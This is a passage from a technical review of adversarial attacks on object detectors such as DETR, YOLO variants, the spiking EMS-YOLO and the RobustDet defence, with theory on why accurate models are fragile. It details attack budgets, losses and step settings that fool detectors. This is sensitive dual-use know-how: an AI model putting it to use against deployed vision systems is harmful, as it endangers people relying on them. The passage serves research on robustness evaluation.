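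| DETR-R50 | COCO | 8/255 | 10 | 0.5–0.95 | 42.1 | 0.97 | Attention, Jayasundara and colleagues |
| DINO-Swin-L | COCO | 8/255 | 10 | 0.5–0.95 | 56.8 | 1.44 | Attention, Jayasundara and colleagues |
| YOLOv3-tiny | COCO, 1,000 images | 8/255 | 10 | 0.5 | 46.8 | about 1.9 | Confidence, Kang and Baek |
| EMS-YOLO | COCO, 1,000 images | 8/255 | 10 | 0.5 | 52.8 | 4.2 | Confidence, Kang and Baek |

Nguyen and colleagues warn against ranking attacks by their published results, since studies differ in detectors, datasets, metrics and attack settings. Ranking detectors by clean mAP has the same problem, because the table mixes two IoU conventions. The threshold matters much less for the attacked scores because they are close to zero. DN-DETR's attacked score, for example, is 0.2 at the 0.5 threshold and 0.1 averaged over all ten thresholds.

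Li and colleagues' three COCO rows allow the fairest comparison between designs, since the detectors share a dataset, a budget, an attack and a type of backbone (ResNet-50). Faster R-CNN, the two-stage detector, did worst. It also did worst when the attack targeted the box loss, with an AP50 of 0.1, compared with 4.8 for FCOS and 6.4 for DN-DETR. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that two-stage detectors are harder to attack than one-stage ones. They explain that each feature in a two-stage detector draws on a smaller region of the image, which helps against local perturbations. That advantage may well disappear when the perturbation covers the whole image, as it does here.

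### Does a larger or newer detector hold up better?

Yahn and colleagues attacked twelve detection transformers, ranging from about 40 million parameters to over a billion. The largest uses EVA, a general-purpose vision model, as its backbone. The standard version of their attack, AFOG, reduced its COCO mAP from 62.1 to 12.2, and that of the much smaller DETR-R50 from 42.1 to 4.1. DETA, with 219 million parameters, fell from 62.9 to 25.6, so it appears to resist the attack better.

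The other versions of AFOG removed most of this apparent advantage. With the same budget and number of steps, the vanishing version reduced DETA to 3.7 and the fabrication version reduced it to 4.3. DETA kept about 40% of its accuracy under the standard attack, but at most 6% in the worst case. AlignDETR, a much smaller model, fell from 51.4 to 18.1 under the standard attack, and to 1.6 and 1.4 under the other two.

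Jayasundara and colleagues attacked eight of the same kinds of detector through their attention scores. With one corruption target throughout, the attack reduced mAPs to between 0.93 and 11.56, and EVA again scored highest. If we take each detector's lowest result from the two studies, none of the twelve keeps more than 4.1 points. EVA still scores highest, but by margins too small to matter to anyone relying on the detector. The results also depend on details within a single attack. Jayasundara and colleagues' attack leaves DETR-R50 with an mAP of 0.97 when it targets the last of six encoder layers and 7.36 when it targets the third.

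The perturbations behind these figures are widespread but small at each pixel. On DETR-R50, Yahn and colleagues' attack changed 97% of the pixels, by an average of 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 4.4 brightness levels. That average is just over half of the permitted change.

*NumbOD* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results for a different attack, which combines errors in boxes and labels with changes to the fine texture of the image, again keeping the noise within a norm bound. Across nine detectors tested on COCO, mean average precision at an IoU of 0.5 fell from between 47.58 and 60.79 to between 0.27 and 5.49. A YOLO model fell from 53.32 to 0.59, and Deformable DETR, which had the highest clean score, fell from 60.79 to 1.69.

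None of the studies in the table covers RT-DETR, a detection transformer built for real-time use, or any YOLO version after YOLOv8. Kang and Baek attacked the small version of YOLOv8 and found that it lost both detections and accuracy. Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024) also attacked YOLOv8 in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, and reported success rates of up to 100% for white-box attacks across the detectors they tested.

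Pham and colleagues' attack has no l-infinity budget. They measure distortion as 1 minus the correlation between the original and altered images, and their attack can stop when distortion reaches a chosen level. Brightening every pixel by 8 levels uses up an l-infinity budget of 8/255, but the correlation stays at 1 as long as no value is clipped at the maximum, so the measured distortion is 0. A success rate at a given correlation therefore can't be converted into the mAP under an 8/255 attack.

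The exact accuracy loss for the newest YOLO versions is an open question, but that is no reason to expect them to be safe, since the detectors that have already failed include one-stage and two-stage models, models with and without anchor boxes, and models with convolutional and transformer backbones.

### How much of the budget does an attacker need?

At a budget of 8/255, detectors under attack score so close to zero that it is hard to tell them apart. Smaller budgets are more informative, but fewer studies report results for them.

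Kang and Baek tested EMS-YOLO, an unusual low-power detector, at three perturbation budgets. Its mAP at an IoU of 0.5 was 0.528 on clean images. The percentage losses they report imply that it fell to about 0.22 at 2/255, 0.10 at 4/255 and 0.042 at 8/255. mAP therefore fell by 31 points over the first two brightness levels, 12 over the next two, and only 6 over the last four.

DETR-R50 falls even faster. Jayasundara and colleagues report that a budget of 2/255, a quarter of their usual one, lowered its COCO mAP from 42.1 to below the 4.1 that AFOG reaches at 8/255. A larger budget could therefore remove only the last few points. Li and colleagues' results at 4/255 fit this pattern.

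None of these studies reports accuracy at 1/255, so they don't show whether the loss between 0 and 2/255 is gradual or comes mostly in the first level. This matters for judging whether a very small budget is harmless. DETR loses an average of about 19 points per level over this range.

Random noise, which lowered DETR-R50's mAP by only 2.2 points at 8/255, had even less effect on DINO-Swin-L, which combines a successor of DETR with a large transformer backbone. Noise reduced DINO-Swin-L's mAP from 56.8 to 56.2, while Jayasundara and colleagues' attack reduced it to 1.44. The attack lowered mAP by about 19 times as much as noise did for DETR-R50, and by about 90 times as much for DINO-Swin-L. Testing with noisy images, as an engineer might do for a poor camera, would therefore have made DINO-Swin-L look sturdier than DETR-R50 and revealed nothing about its behaviour under attack.

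### What the detector reports under attack

A low mAP does not show whether boxes are missing or invented. Chow and colleagues show both failures on a photograph of a person on a bicycle. SSD300 outputs no boxes after the vanishing attack and many high-confidence boxes after the fabrication attack.

Many attacks raise the loss without targeting a particular type of error. To identify the resulting errors, Li and colleagues used COCO's analysis tool. It starts with a precision-recall curve at a strict overlap threshold of 0.75 and relaxes the rules one at a time. It first accepts an overlap of 0.5, then ignores badly placed boxes, confusion with similar classes, confusion with any other class, and finally boxes drawn on background. The increase in the area under the curve at each step measures how much that type of error had reduced it. Any area still missing at the end comes from objects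 that the detector never found.

An attack on the classification loss of Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR mainly caused all three to miss more objects and to report more objects where there was only background. Increased confusion between classes was a smaller effect.

The detectors in this part of the study were adversarially trained, so the breakdown of errors does not directly describe an undefended model. There is still good reason to expect similar errors from one. These detectors' classification loss covers background as well as objects, so raising it can both hide real objects and create false ones. Mislabelling a person as a dog also raises the loss, but a detector has far more background locations than objects to get wrong.

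Object size also makes some difference. When Li and colleagues attacked the box loss of undefended detectors at 4/255, DN-DETR's average precision, averaged over IoU thresholds, fell to 5.1 on large objects, 2.4 on medium ones and 0.3 on small ones. FCOS fell to 4.0 on large objects and to nothing measurable on small ones. Both detectors were also better at large objects before the attack. These remaining scores are tiny, and the attack on the classification loss removed nearly all of what was left.

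Yahn and colleagues examined the images on which the AFOG attack failed. Most often, the detector still found the central subject, such as a person in the foreground. In one of these images, the attack had concentrated on a distant person at the edge and produced many false boxes there, so even an unsuccessful attack can leave the output badly wrong.

### EMS-YOLO and the failure that keeps the count

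Kang and Baek (April 2026) tested whether accuracy and the number of detections fall together under attack, and found one detector for which they did not. Operators therefore may not be able to rely on a sudden drop in reported objects to notice an attack.

That detector, EMS-YOLO, is a spiking neural network. The units of an ordinary network pass decimal numbers to each other, while those of a spiking network send short pulses. Each unit keeps a running total, called the membrane potential, which partly leaks away between time steps:

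$$U_t = \beta U_{t-1} + X_t$$

Here $X_t$ is the new input and $\beta$ is the share of the old total that remains. When the total exceeds a threshold, the unit sends a pulse and resets. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and the threshold is 1. A steady input of 0.6 brings the total to 0.6, then 0.9, then 1.05, so the unit sends a pulse at the third step. With a steady input of 0.5, the total approaches 1 but never exceeds it, so the unit never sends one. A small change in the input can thus delay or cancel a pulse.

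Spiking networks are appealing because they use little power. On specialised chips they can replace most multiplications with additions, and Kang and Baek cite an energy use of 0.9 picojoules for an addition and 4.6 for a multiplication followed by an addition. Of the four spiking detectors Kang and Baek tested, only EMS-YOLO met all their conditions for running on such chips. It uses pulses that are either on or off, works by addition alone and avoids dense matrix calculations, except at its input and output.

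The attack was PGD with ten steps, each a quarter of the budget, on the first 1,000 images of COCO's 2017 validation set. It minimised the sum of detection confidences over all output cells. This objective is close to that of a vanishing attack, because a detector reports no objects if all its confidences are low enough, though Kang and Baek call the attack untargeted.

At 8/255, the attack removed 99.6% of YOLOv3-tiny's detections and cut its mAP by 95.9%, as the attack's objective suggests it would. YOLOv3-tiny is an ordinary detector from which EMS-YOLO takes its detection head. EMS-YOLO's mAP fell almost as far, from 0.528 to 0.042, but it lost only 29.0% of its detections. In one example image, EMS-YOLO found five objects correctly before the attack and still reported five afterwards, all in places where there was no object.

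The 71% that remain are a count of boxes above the confidence threshold of 0.25. They need not be the same boxes as before, and new false detections can make up for real ones that have disappeared. To measure the gap between count and accuracy, Kang and Baek define a Quality Corruption Index:

$$\mathrm{QCI} = 100 \left( 1 - \frac{\mathrm{mAP}_{\text{attacked}}}{\mathrm{mAP}_{\text{clean}}} \right) - \mathrm{DRR}$$

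The detection rate reduction (DRR) is the percentage of detections lost. An index near zero means that the number of detections and accuracy fell by similar proportions, while a high index means that accuracy fell much further.

| Detector | l-infinity budget | Detections lost (%) | mAP lost (%) | QCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMS-YOLO | 2/255 | 75.4 | 59.1 | −16.3 |
| EMS-YOLO | 4/255 | 72.2 | 81.0 | +8.8 |
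| EMS-YOLO | 8/255 | 29.0 | 92.0 | +63.0 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 8/255 | 99.6 | 95.9 | −3.7 |
| SpikeYOLO | 8/255 | 85.6 | 91.1 | +5.5 |
| SpikingYOLOX | 4/255 | 99.2 | 96.8 | −2.4 |
| Adv-SpikingYOLOX | 4/255 | 99.2 | 95.2 | −4.0 |

The pattern also appeared under l2 budgets, where the index for EMS-YOLO rose from −2.5 to +34.4 as the budget grew. It was weaker with a different attack loss, which removed 69.1% of detections at 8/255 and left a mAP of 0.063. Results varied greatly from image to image. Among 980 images with at least one detection before the attack, 88% lost more precision than detections, and the other 12% mainly lost detections.

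Only one of the four spiking detectors, EMS-YOLO, behaved this way. It differs from the other three in its backbone, in how it encodes numbers as pulses, and in its suitability for low-power chips. Kang and Baek accept that they cannot tell from one model whether the chip-friendly design causes the failure. In the ordinary detectors they tested, the number of detections and the accuracy fell together, including in YOLOv3-tiny after they had compressed it in several ways.

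The other limit is that the index depends on the strength of the attack. When Kang and Baek increased the number of PGD steps from 10 to 100, the index at 8/255 fell from +63.0 to +5.6. With APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, it fell to +0.4, and EMS-YOLO lost 89.0% of its detections. Its mAP under APGD was 0.056, slightly higher than the 0.042 under the ten-step attack, which takes much less computation.

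Kang and Baek read this as a reversal of the usual order, with the weakest attack producing the most dangerous failure. They argue that EMS-YOLO's gradients are not simply misleading the attack. If the gradients were uninformative, perturbations computed on other models should work better than direct attacks, but they had almost no effect on EMS-YOLO. Adding a term to the attack that disturbs the membrane potentials lowered EMS-YOLO's mAP by a further 2.4 percentage points, but changed the mAP of the other three spiking detectors by at most 0.5 points.

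Their own table suggests a simpler explanation, that ten steps were too few. Every perturbation allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so an attacker with the larger budget could reuse the smaller perturbations and remove 75.4% of detections. The ten-step attack at 8/255 removed only 29.0%, so it almost certainly stopped far from the best solution. The attack minimizes the sum of confidences, which is not quite the same as the number of detections, but such a large gap is hard to explain otherwise. The steps also grow with the budget. At 8/255 they are four times as large as at 2/255, and a search with such coarse steps can miss good solutions even when the gradients are informative.

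If this is right, the study shows less about spiking networks than its authors suggest. But the detector does report wrong boxes on these images at its normal threshold, and an attacker who wants that outcome can stop after ten steps. On an ordinary detector, a mislabelling attack such as TOG's can also preserve the boxes while making the labels wrong, so a steady box count doesn't prove that a detector is working properly.

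Kang and Baek found that the detections that remained under attack had lower confidence, smaller boxes and less varied classes than detections on clean images. A monitor could observe these differences without knowing the true objects. But how badly the detector failed varied so much between images that they doubt any fixed threshold would catch the failures reliably.

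## Why does high accuracy on ordinary images not protect a detector?

A detector can have a high clean mAP and an attacked mAP near zero because the two measure different quantities. Training and ordinary testing both deal with the expected loss,

$$R_{\text{clean}} = \mathbb{E}\left[ \mathcal{L}(x; O, W) \right]$$

where the average runs over the images $x$, with their true objects $O$, that the detector is likely to receive. What matters under attack is the expected worst-case loss,

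$$R_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}\left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta; O, W) \right]$$

The adversarial risk $R_{\text{adv}}$ cannot be smaller than the clean risk $R_{\text{clean}}$, because the attacker can always leave the image unchanged ($\delta = 0$), but a small $R_{\text{clean}}$ does not limit how large $R_{\text{adv}}$ can be. At a budget of 8/255, a pixel value that is not close to black or white can take 17 different values, so a 640 by 640 colour image has up to $17^{1{,}228{,}800}$ permitted versions, of which a clean test set contains one. The detector may fail on so few of the others that random sampling would never find a failure, but an attacker who follows the gradient can find one in about ten steps.

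Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) make the same point about classifiers in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. A classifier can have high test accuracy and still have adversarial examples, as long as they make up only a tiny share of naturally occurring inputs.

Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split a classifier's worst-case risk into ordinary accuracy and stability, which is whether the prediction stays the same under perturbation, whatever the true label. A clean test set measures only accuracy, and *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) shows that improving accuracy may not help at all when stability is low. Suppose a perturbation flips 90% of a two-class classifier's answers, right and wrong alike. A classifier with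 95% clean accuracy then gets 14% of perturbed inputs right, but one with 99% clean accuracy gets only 10.8% right, because it has fewer wrong answers for the perturbation to correct. A real attacker would leave wrong answers unchanged, and the two classifiers would score 9.5% and 9.9%.

### How a million tiny changes add up

Suppose a YOLO-type detector gives a person an objectness of 0.98. The raw score behind it, before the logistic function, is about 4. To reduce the objectness to 0.25, the usual confidence threshold, an attacker must lower the raw score to −1.1, a fall of 5.1. If the detector responds linearly, the largest possible fall is $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, where $g_i$ is now the gradient of the raw score for input $i$. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, the attack succeeds if

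$$\sum_i |g_i| \ge \frac{5.1}{8/255} \approx 163$$

Spread evenly over 1,228,800 inputs, this is 0.00013 per input, which is how much the raw score would move if a single colour value went from zero to full brightness. Anyone who tested the detector one pixel at a time would therefore find it extremely stable.

Random noise that moves every input up or down by the full 8/255 would typically change the score by about 0.005, leaving the objectness at 0.98. In practice, the gradient is likely to be concentrated around the object. If all of it fell on a region of 100 by 100 pixels, the average gradient there would be 0.0054 per input, and noise would change the score by about 0.03, which is still far too little to matter.

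An attack needs a much smaller gradient sum when the detector barely finds the object. Lowering the objectness from 0.30 to 0.25 requires the raw score to fall by only 0.25, which takes a gradient sum of 8.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this accumulation over many inputs as their main explanation for adversarial examples. They tested it on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by up to a quarter of the brightness range. That limit is far larger than those used on detectors, but the images are small and almost purely black and white.

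They also trained another digit classifier on noisy images. One-step attacks caused an error rate of 89.4% without this training, and 86.2% or 90.4% with it, depending on the type of noise. Random noise rarely lines up with the gradient, so few of the noisy training images contained perturbations like those used in the attacks.

However, a large number of inputs isn't enough to make a model vulnerable. A light meter that averages all pixels also has over a million inputs, but its weights add up to 1, so changing each pixel by at most 8/255 changes its reading by at most 8/255. The linear argument doesn't explain why training produces detectors whose many small gradients add up to a large effect.

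A linear approximation also underestimates the damage, because detectors are only approximately linear. Choi and Tian compared one-step and ten-step attacks on YOLOv4, which had a clean mAP of 80.10 on KITTI at an IoU threshold of 0.5. At 2/255, one step on the objectness loss lowered mAP by 10.49 points and ten steps lowered it by 42.64. At 8/255, the drops were 27.31 and 55.83 points. These figures measure curvature only roughly, because mAP is not proportional to the loss. Still, the gradient clearly changes a lot within two brightness levels, where a linear approximation should work best.

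Goodfellow and colleagues did not think deep networks have to be this fragile. Unlike a linear model, a large enough network can represent a function that stays constant around each training image and still separates the classes. Ordinary training doesn't favor such a function, because staying constant around each image does not lower the expected loss.

### Features that predict well and break easily

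One explanation for the large gradient sums is that many faint patterns in images really do help to predict the right answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if

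$$\mathbb{E}\left[ y f(x) \right] \ge \rho > 0$$

and robustly useful if it still points the right way after the worst permitted perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \min_{\delta} \, y f(x+\delta) \right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Standard training favours any feature that satisfies the first condition, whether or not it satisfies the second.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) earlier studied a simple setting of this kind in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, and *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) gives a version with specific numbers. One strong feature equals the label 90% of the time. Each of $d$ weak features follows a normal distribution with mean $10y/\sqrt{d}$ and standard deviation 1. If $d$ is 1,228,800, each mean is 0.009 from zero, so a single weak feature predicts the label barely better than a coin toss. But the average of all the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.0009,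 which puts its mean ten standard deviations from zero on the correct side, and a classifier that uses this average is almost never wrong.

An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.018, less than 2% of its natural spread, moves the average ten standard deviations onto the wrong side, and accuracy falls from almost 100% to almost 0%. Training for accuracy selects the weak features, even though a classifier that used only the strong feature would keep its 90% accuracy under this attack.

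Ilyas and colleagues looked for such features in real images with two experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one, they perturbed each training image slightly until a standard network assigned it a different class, then labelled it with that class. A picture might now be labelled "dog" although a person would still see a cat. A new network trained on these apparently mislabelled pictures reached good accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

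One version of the experiment chose the new labels at random. Another gave all images in each class the same wrong label, for example labeling every cat a dog. In this second version, a network that learned from the visible animal would call real cats dogs, so good accuracy on ordinary images has to come from the perturbations.

The other experiment used training pictures that kept mainly the features an adversarially trained network relied on. For each original training image, the researchers altered an unrelated picture until that network responded to both in nearly the same way. Standard training on the altered pictures produced a classifier with good accuracy on both clean and attacked images. When the researchers made the pictures with a standard network instead, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness. The training data can therefore make a model fragile even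 when the training method stays the same.

This explanation is the best tested, and it also accounts for why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar fragile features. But Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that it is not complete. Nakkiran has constructed adversarial examples that do not use such features and from which a new network learns nothing useful. The experiments used classifiers, so applying their results to detectors is an inference, but a reasonable one because most detector backbones start out as classifiers.

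It is less clear how foreign these features are to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that human vision may be too coarse to detect them, or that people cannot grasp fine patterns spread over a whole image. It also describes an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images, and did well above chance on most of them.

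The title of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points to a different cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so several features share the same units and can interfere with each other. If attackers exploit this interference, the problem lies at least partly in how networks store information and not only in the images. This account would still have to explain why a second network can learn to recognise real dogs from perturbations computed on the first.

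### Does robustness need more data?

Schmidt and colleagues propose that a training set can be large enough for accuracy and still too small for robustness. They prove this for a simple case with two classes. Each example is a list of $d$ numbers, equal to the class's mean vector $\pm\theta$ plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every number. A learner has to estimate $\theta$ from examples. In the range of noise they study, a single example is enough for an error rate below 1%. The number of examples needed for a similarly low error under attack is at least

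$$n \approx \frac{\epsilon^2 \sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

apart from a constant factor, and this holds for every possible learning method.

Suppose $d$ is again 1,228,800, each number in $\theta$ is +1 or −1, and $\sigma$ is 20. A learner that uses one example as its estimate of $\theta$ gets weights that are nearly all noise, about 16 in size where they should be 1. It still classifies new examples with an error rate of only about 0.3%, because the noise averages out over more than a million inputs. But an attacker can exploit every oversized weight, so a change of 0.06 per input is enough to cancel the average signal. If the learner averages 400 examples, the noise in the weights shrinks twentyfold, and the attacker needs a change of about 0.86 per input. Robustness improves by a factor of nearly 14, but clean accuracy rises by only 0.3 points, a difference that could easily go unnoticed on a test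 set.

Results on CIFAR-10 fit this account. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network that resisted attack on almost all its training images but on only 47% of test images, while its clean test accuracy was about 87%. The robustness it learned in training didn't carry over to new images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the same approach reached about 90% accuracy under attack. Schmidt and colleagues also show that when nearly all of an image's pixels are black or white, rounding each pixel to one or the other removes most of the need for the extra training data that robustness requires, but photographs of streets can't be rounded this way.

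Zhai and colleagues argue that most of the extra data can be unlabelled images, because measuring stability does not require knowing the right answer. They report improvements on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Two later papers study how more data affects robust models' accuracy on unperturbed (clean) images, so they do not contradict Schmidt and colleagues' bound, which concerns errors under attack. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves that additional data can at first widen the difference in clean error between adversarially trained and standard models. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) finds that more data can raise or lower a robust model's accuracy on clean images.

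The argument probably applies to detectors, whose training sets are small by the standards of image classification. Li and colleagues give this as one reason for starting from a backbone already adversarially trained on a larger dataset. The theorem covers only the simple model, and we cannot use its constants to work out how many street scenes a detector would need.

### Do accuracy and robustness conflict?

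Tsipras and colleagues argue that accuracy and robustness may inherently conflict. They prove this for the example with one strong feature and many weak ones, where a classifier needs the weak features for nearly perfect accuracy but must ignore them to resist the attack.

The conflict would disappear if the strong feature were always right, instead of being wrong 10% of the time. Real photographs probably have a reliable feature, since people recognise a pedestrian just as well after a change of eight brightness levels. If every two images with different correct answers differ by more than 16/255 in at least one pixel value, no image lies within 8/255 of both, so some function gives the right answer for every image under every permitted perturbation. Photographs with and without a pedestrian nearly always differ by more than that, but such a function may be very hard to learn.

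Schmidt and colleagues' model is a similar counterexample, because the same simple classifier becomes both accurate and robust with enough data. Goodfellow and colleagues even found that adversarial training reduced a digit classifier's error on clean images from 0.94% to 0.84%, although digits are an easy case and they trained against a one-step attack.

A more recent position paper, *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026), traces the trade-off to shortcuts, which are correlations that hold in the training environment but fail elsewhere. It recommends models that use only the causes of the right answer, since these remain predictive when conditions change. This may well help a detector that moves from sunny streets to snowy ones, but it is less clear that it would stop an attacker who can change each pixel only slightly. A detector could rely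 on the right parts of a pedestrian and still detect them in a way that a million tiny changes can disrupt.

The objections are strong enough to reject a general law that accurate models must be fragile. With present methods and datasets, however, adversarially trained detectors do lose clean mAP. Low accuracy does not make an ordinarily trained detector robust.

### What is particular to detectors

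Everything so far applies to classifiers as well. Detectors have further weaknesses, and the evidence for them varies in quality.

A detector usually inherits its backbone from an image classifier, along with whatever fragile features the classifier learned. All the detector's outputs depend on that backbone, so an attack on one output also harms the others, an effect that Zhang and Wang measured.

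Li and colleagues also measured how well attacks transfer between adversarially trained detectors. Perturbations computed on other detectors with the same type of backbone reduced DN-DETR's AP50 on COCO to about 34, and those from detectors with a different backbone reduced it to between 35.3 and 35.9, so sharing a backbone type made the attacks only slightly more effective. Detectors with adversarially pre-trained backbones keep more of their accuracy under attack, which is stronger evidence that the backbone affects robustness.

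A classifier has to get one answer right per image, whereas YOLOv3 has to keep more than 10,000 background boxes below the detection threshold. If an attack raised each of them above the threshold with a probability of only 1 in 10,000, there would still be about one false box per image. This calculation is only an illustration, and real boxes are far from independent. To make an object vanish, an attacker must usually suppress several boxes, but this redundancy evidently doesn't help much, presumably because neighbouring boxes use nearly the same features.

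Choi and Tian attacked YOLOv4 on KITTI with ten steps at 8/255. Attacking the objectness loss removed 55.83 points of mAP, compared with 10.66 for the box loss and 9.59 for the class loss. The objectness attack thus did more than five times as much damage as either of the others, and the advantage of about 45% that they report is a difference in mAP points. In their example images, the objectness attack also produced many false boxes. They suggest, only as a possible explanation for the larger drop in mAP, that the class and box outputs depend heavily on objectness.

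The confidence threshold makes it easy for an attack to remove objects detected with low confidence, but it cannot explain the collapse in mAP, because mAP also counts boxes that score far below the threshold. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) may make some attacks more damaging, but attacks can succeed without it. Zhang and Wang's attacks had already damaged the boxes before NMS, and DETR fails even though it doesn't use NMS.

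Fast detectors process the whole image at once, so the score for a pedestrian can depend on pixels far from the pedestrian. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues tested this with YOLOv2 on VOC in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (2019). They placed a computed 100 by 100 pixel patch in the top-left corner of 416 by 416 images, using only images where the patch did not touch any object of the attacked class. The attack lowered that class's scores and left objectness alone, and the evaluation ignored false boxes on the patch. mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 still fell from 76.04 to 55.42. Accuracy fell most for trains and aeroplanes, by almost 35 points. White and random patches did not reduce accuracy.

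The detector resisted the patches better when it was trained with a penalty for letting features outside a box influence that box's score. Because this training changed how the detector used context, the improvement is good evidence that context causes part of the weakness. Limiting the network's receptive field was a poor solution because it lowered mAP on clean images.

Lian, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Attack Anything*, replaced the entire background of COCO images with a single computed pattern and left the objects untouched. YOLOv5x's mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 fell from 0.689 to 0.261. A background of random noise reduced it to 0.593, so about 10 percentage points of the loss came from removing the normal surroundings and another 33 from the pattern. Most of the objects the detector still found were in front of or among other objects, such as a phone held by a person.

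Neither experiment limits how far a background pixel may change, so they show that attacks can work through context, but not how much context contributes at 8/255. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) comes closer to measuring this, using one-step attacks on classifiers. Removing the perturbation from the background made the classifiers considerably more robust. But the objects covered only about a fifth of the pixels, so this also removed about four fifths of the perturbation. The accumulation argument predicts that this would weaken the attack even if the background had no special importance. A fair comparison would remove the perturbation from a random area of the same size.

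Zhang and Wang observed that the gradients of a detector's separate losses conflict. This conflict should hinder an attacker who adds the losses together, so it does not explain the detector's vulnerability. Choi and Tian's figures suggest that it hinders an attack with more steps very little. At 8/255 on KITTI, a one-step attack on the sum of all losses lowered mAP by 22.04 points, compared with 27.31 for an attack on the objectness loss alone. With ten steps, the two attacks lowered it by 55.48 and 55.83 points.

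The disagreement between gradients could matter more to someone defending a detector. Zhang and Wang found that adversarial training against the summed loss gave worse results than computing a separate attack for each loss and training on the more damaging one. When Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger attack, the two methods performed about equally well. Researchers have measured the disagreement, but its importance for robustness is still a conjecture.

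## How can one tell whether a defended detector is robust?

When a defended detector keeps a high mAP under attack, either the defence works or the attack missed perturbations that would have fooled the detector. The score alone doesn't show which. In one well-documented case, other researchers changed a single setting of the attack and nearly all of the defence's measured robustness disappeared.

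### How a weak attack makes a defence look strong

One mistake is to leave part of the budget unused. PGD with step size $\alpha$ and $T$ steps can move a pixel value by at most $\alpha T$ from its starting point. An attack that starts from the clean image and takes ten steps of half a brightness level (0.5/255) therefore tests perturbations of at most 5/255, even if it is labeled 8/255.

An attack's steps can also be too large. If each step equals the whole budget of 8, a pixel value that starts at 120 can only be 112, 120 or 128. With steps of 2, it can take nine values, and the attack computes gradients at many intermediate images.

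A tester may also overestimate robustness by attacking the wrong part of the loss. Li and colleagues used VOC and perturbations of up to 8/255 to test an SSD detector trained adversarially with Zhang and Wang's method. Its AP50 was 38.1 when they attacked the box loss and 19.6 when they attacked the classification loss, so attacking only the box loss would have made the detector look almost twice as robust.

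Gradients can be useless to an attacker even when the detector is fragile, a problem known as masked or obfuscated gradients. For example, if someone multiplies all of a YOLO-type detector's raw objectness scores by 100 before the logistic function, a box around a person with a raw score of 4 gets 400, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to an objectness $C$ of exactly 1. The slope of the logistic function, $C(1-C)$, is then 0, so an attack that tries to lower this objectness receives no gradient from the box.

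Yet the detector is now slightly easier to fool, because the original raw score only has to fall to about −0.01, rather than −1.1, to bring the objectness below 0.25. An attacker can get around the masking by lowering the raw score directly, or by computing the perturbation on a copy without the multiplication. Rounding, random changes and saturated units inside a real defence can hide gradients in a similar way.

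### RobustDet and the size of a step

Adversarial training had lowered the clean mAP of earlier robust versions of SSD by more than 25 points. In *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, Dong, Wei and Lin (2022) tried to avoid this drop. They observed that training on attacked images tended to raise the loss on clean images, and vice versa. They concluded that a detector should process the two kinds of image with different filters.

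Their detector, RobustDet, has $M$ sets of convolution filters, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_M$. A separate network, the discriminator, examines each image and outputs weights $\pi_1$ to $\pi_M$ that add up to 1. The detector then uses the mixture

$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \pi_i \theta_i$$

Training pushes the weights for clean and attacked images apart until their Jensen-Shannon divergence reaches 0.6. The maximum is 0.69 if one uses natural logarithms, so the discriminator works almost like a switch. With only two sets of filters, it would have to give about 98% of the weight to one set for clean images and about 98% to the other for attacked images.

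RobustDet lost nearly all its measured robustness when the attack took smaller steps. In the original tests on VOC, it lost only about 2 points of clean mAP and kept 41.5 under an attack on the classification loss at 8/255. A version that also learned to reconstruct the clean image kept 45.9. Li and colleagues, who call the method AARD, then reran the released code and weights with the same budget. They changed only the step size, from the whole budget to a quarter of it, and RobustDet's AP50 fell to 0.7.

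The table compares AP50 on VOC in the two studies. All attacks target the classification loss at 8/255.

| SSD version | Clean, Dong and colleagues | Attacked, Dong and colleagues | Clean, Li and colleagues | Attacked, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 77.5 | 1.8 | 76.2 | 1.3 |
| Zhang and Wang's training | 48.0 | 29.1 | 55.3 | 19.6 |
| Chen and colleagues' training | 51.3 | 22.4 | 54.2 | 21.0 |
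| RobustDet | 75.4 | 41.5 | 75.4 | 0.7 |

RobustDet scored lower than the undefended SSD, though both scores are so close to zero that the difference means little. Attacks on other losses gave similar results, with RobustDet's AP50 falling from 45.2 to 3.9 for the box loss and from 42.4 to 1.0 for the class-weighted loss. The two adversarially trained detectors kept about 20 points under the smaller steps. Their clean scores suggest that the two studies used different trained copies, so the step size may not be the only cause of the drop from 29.1 to 19.6.

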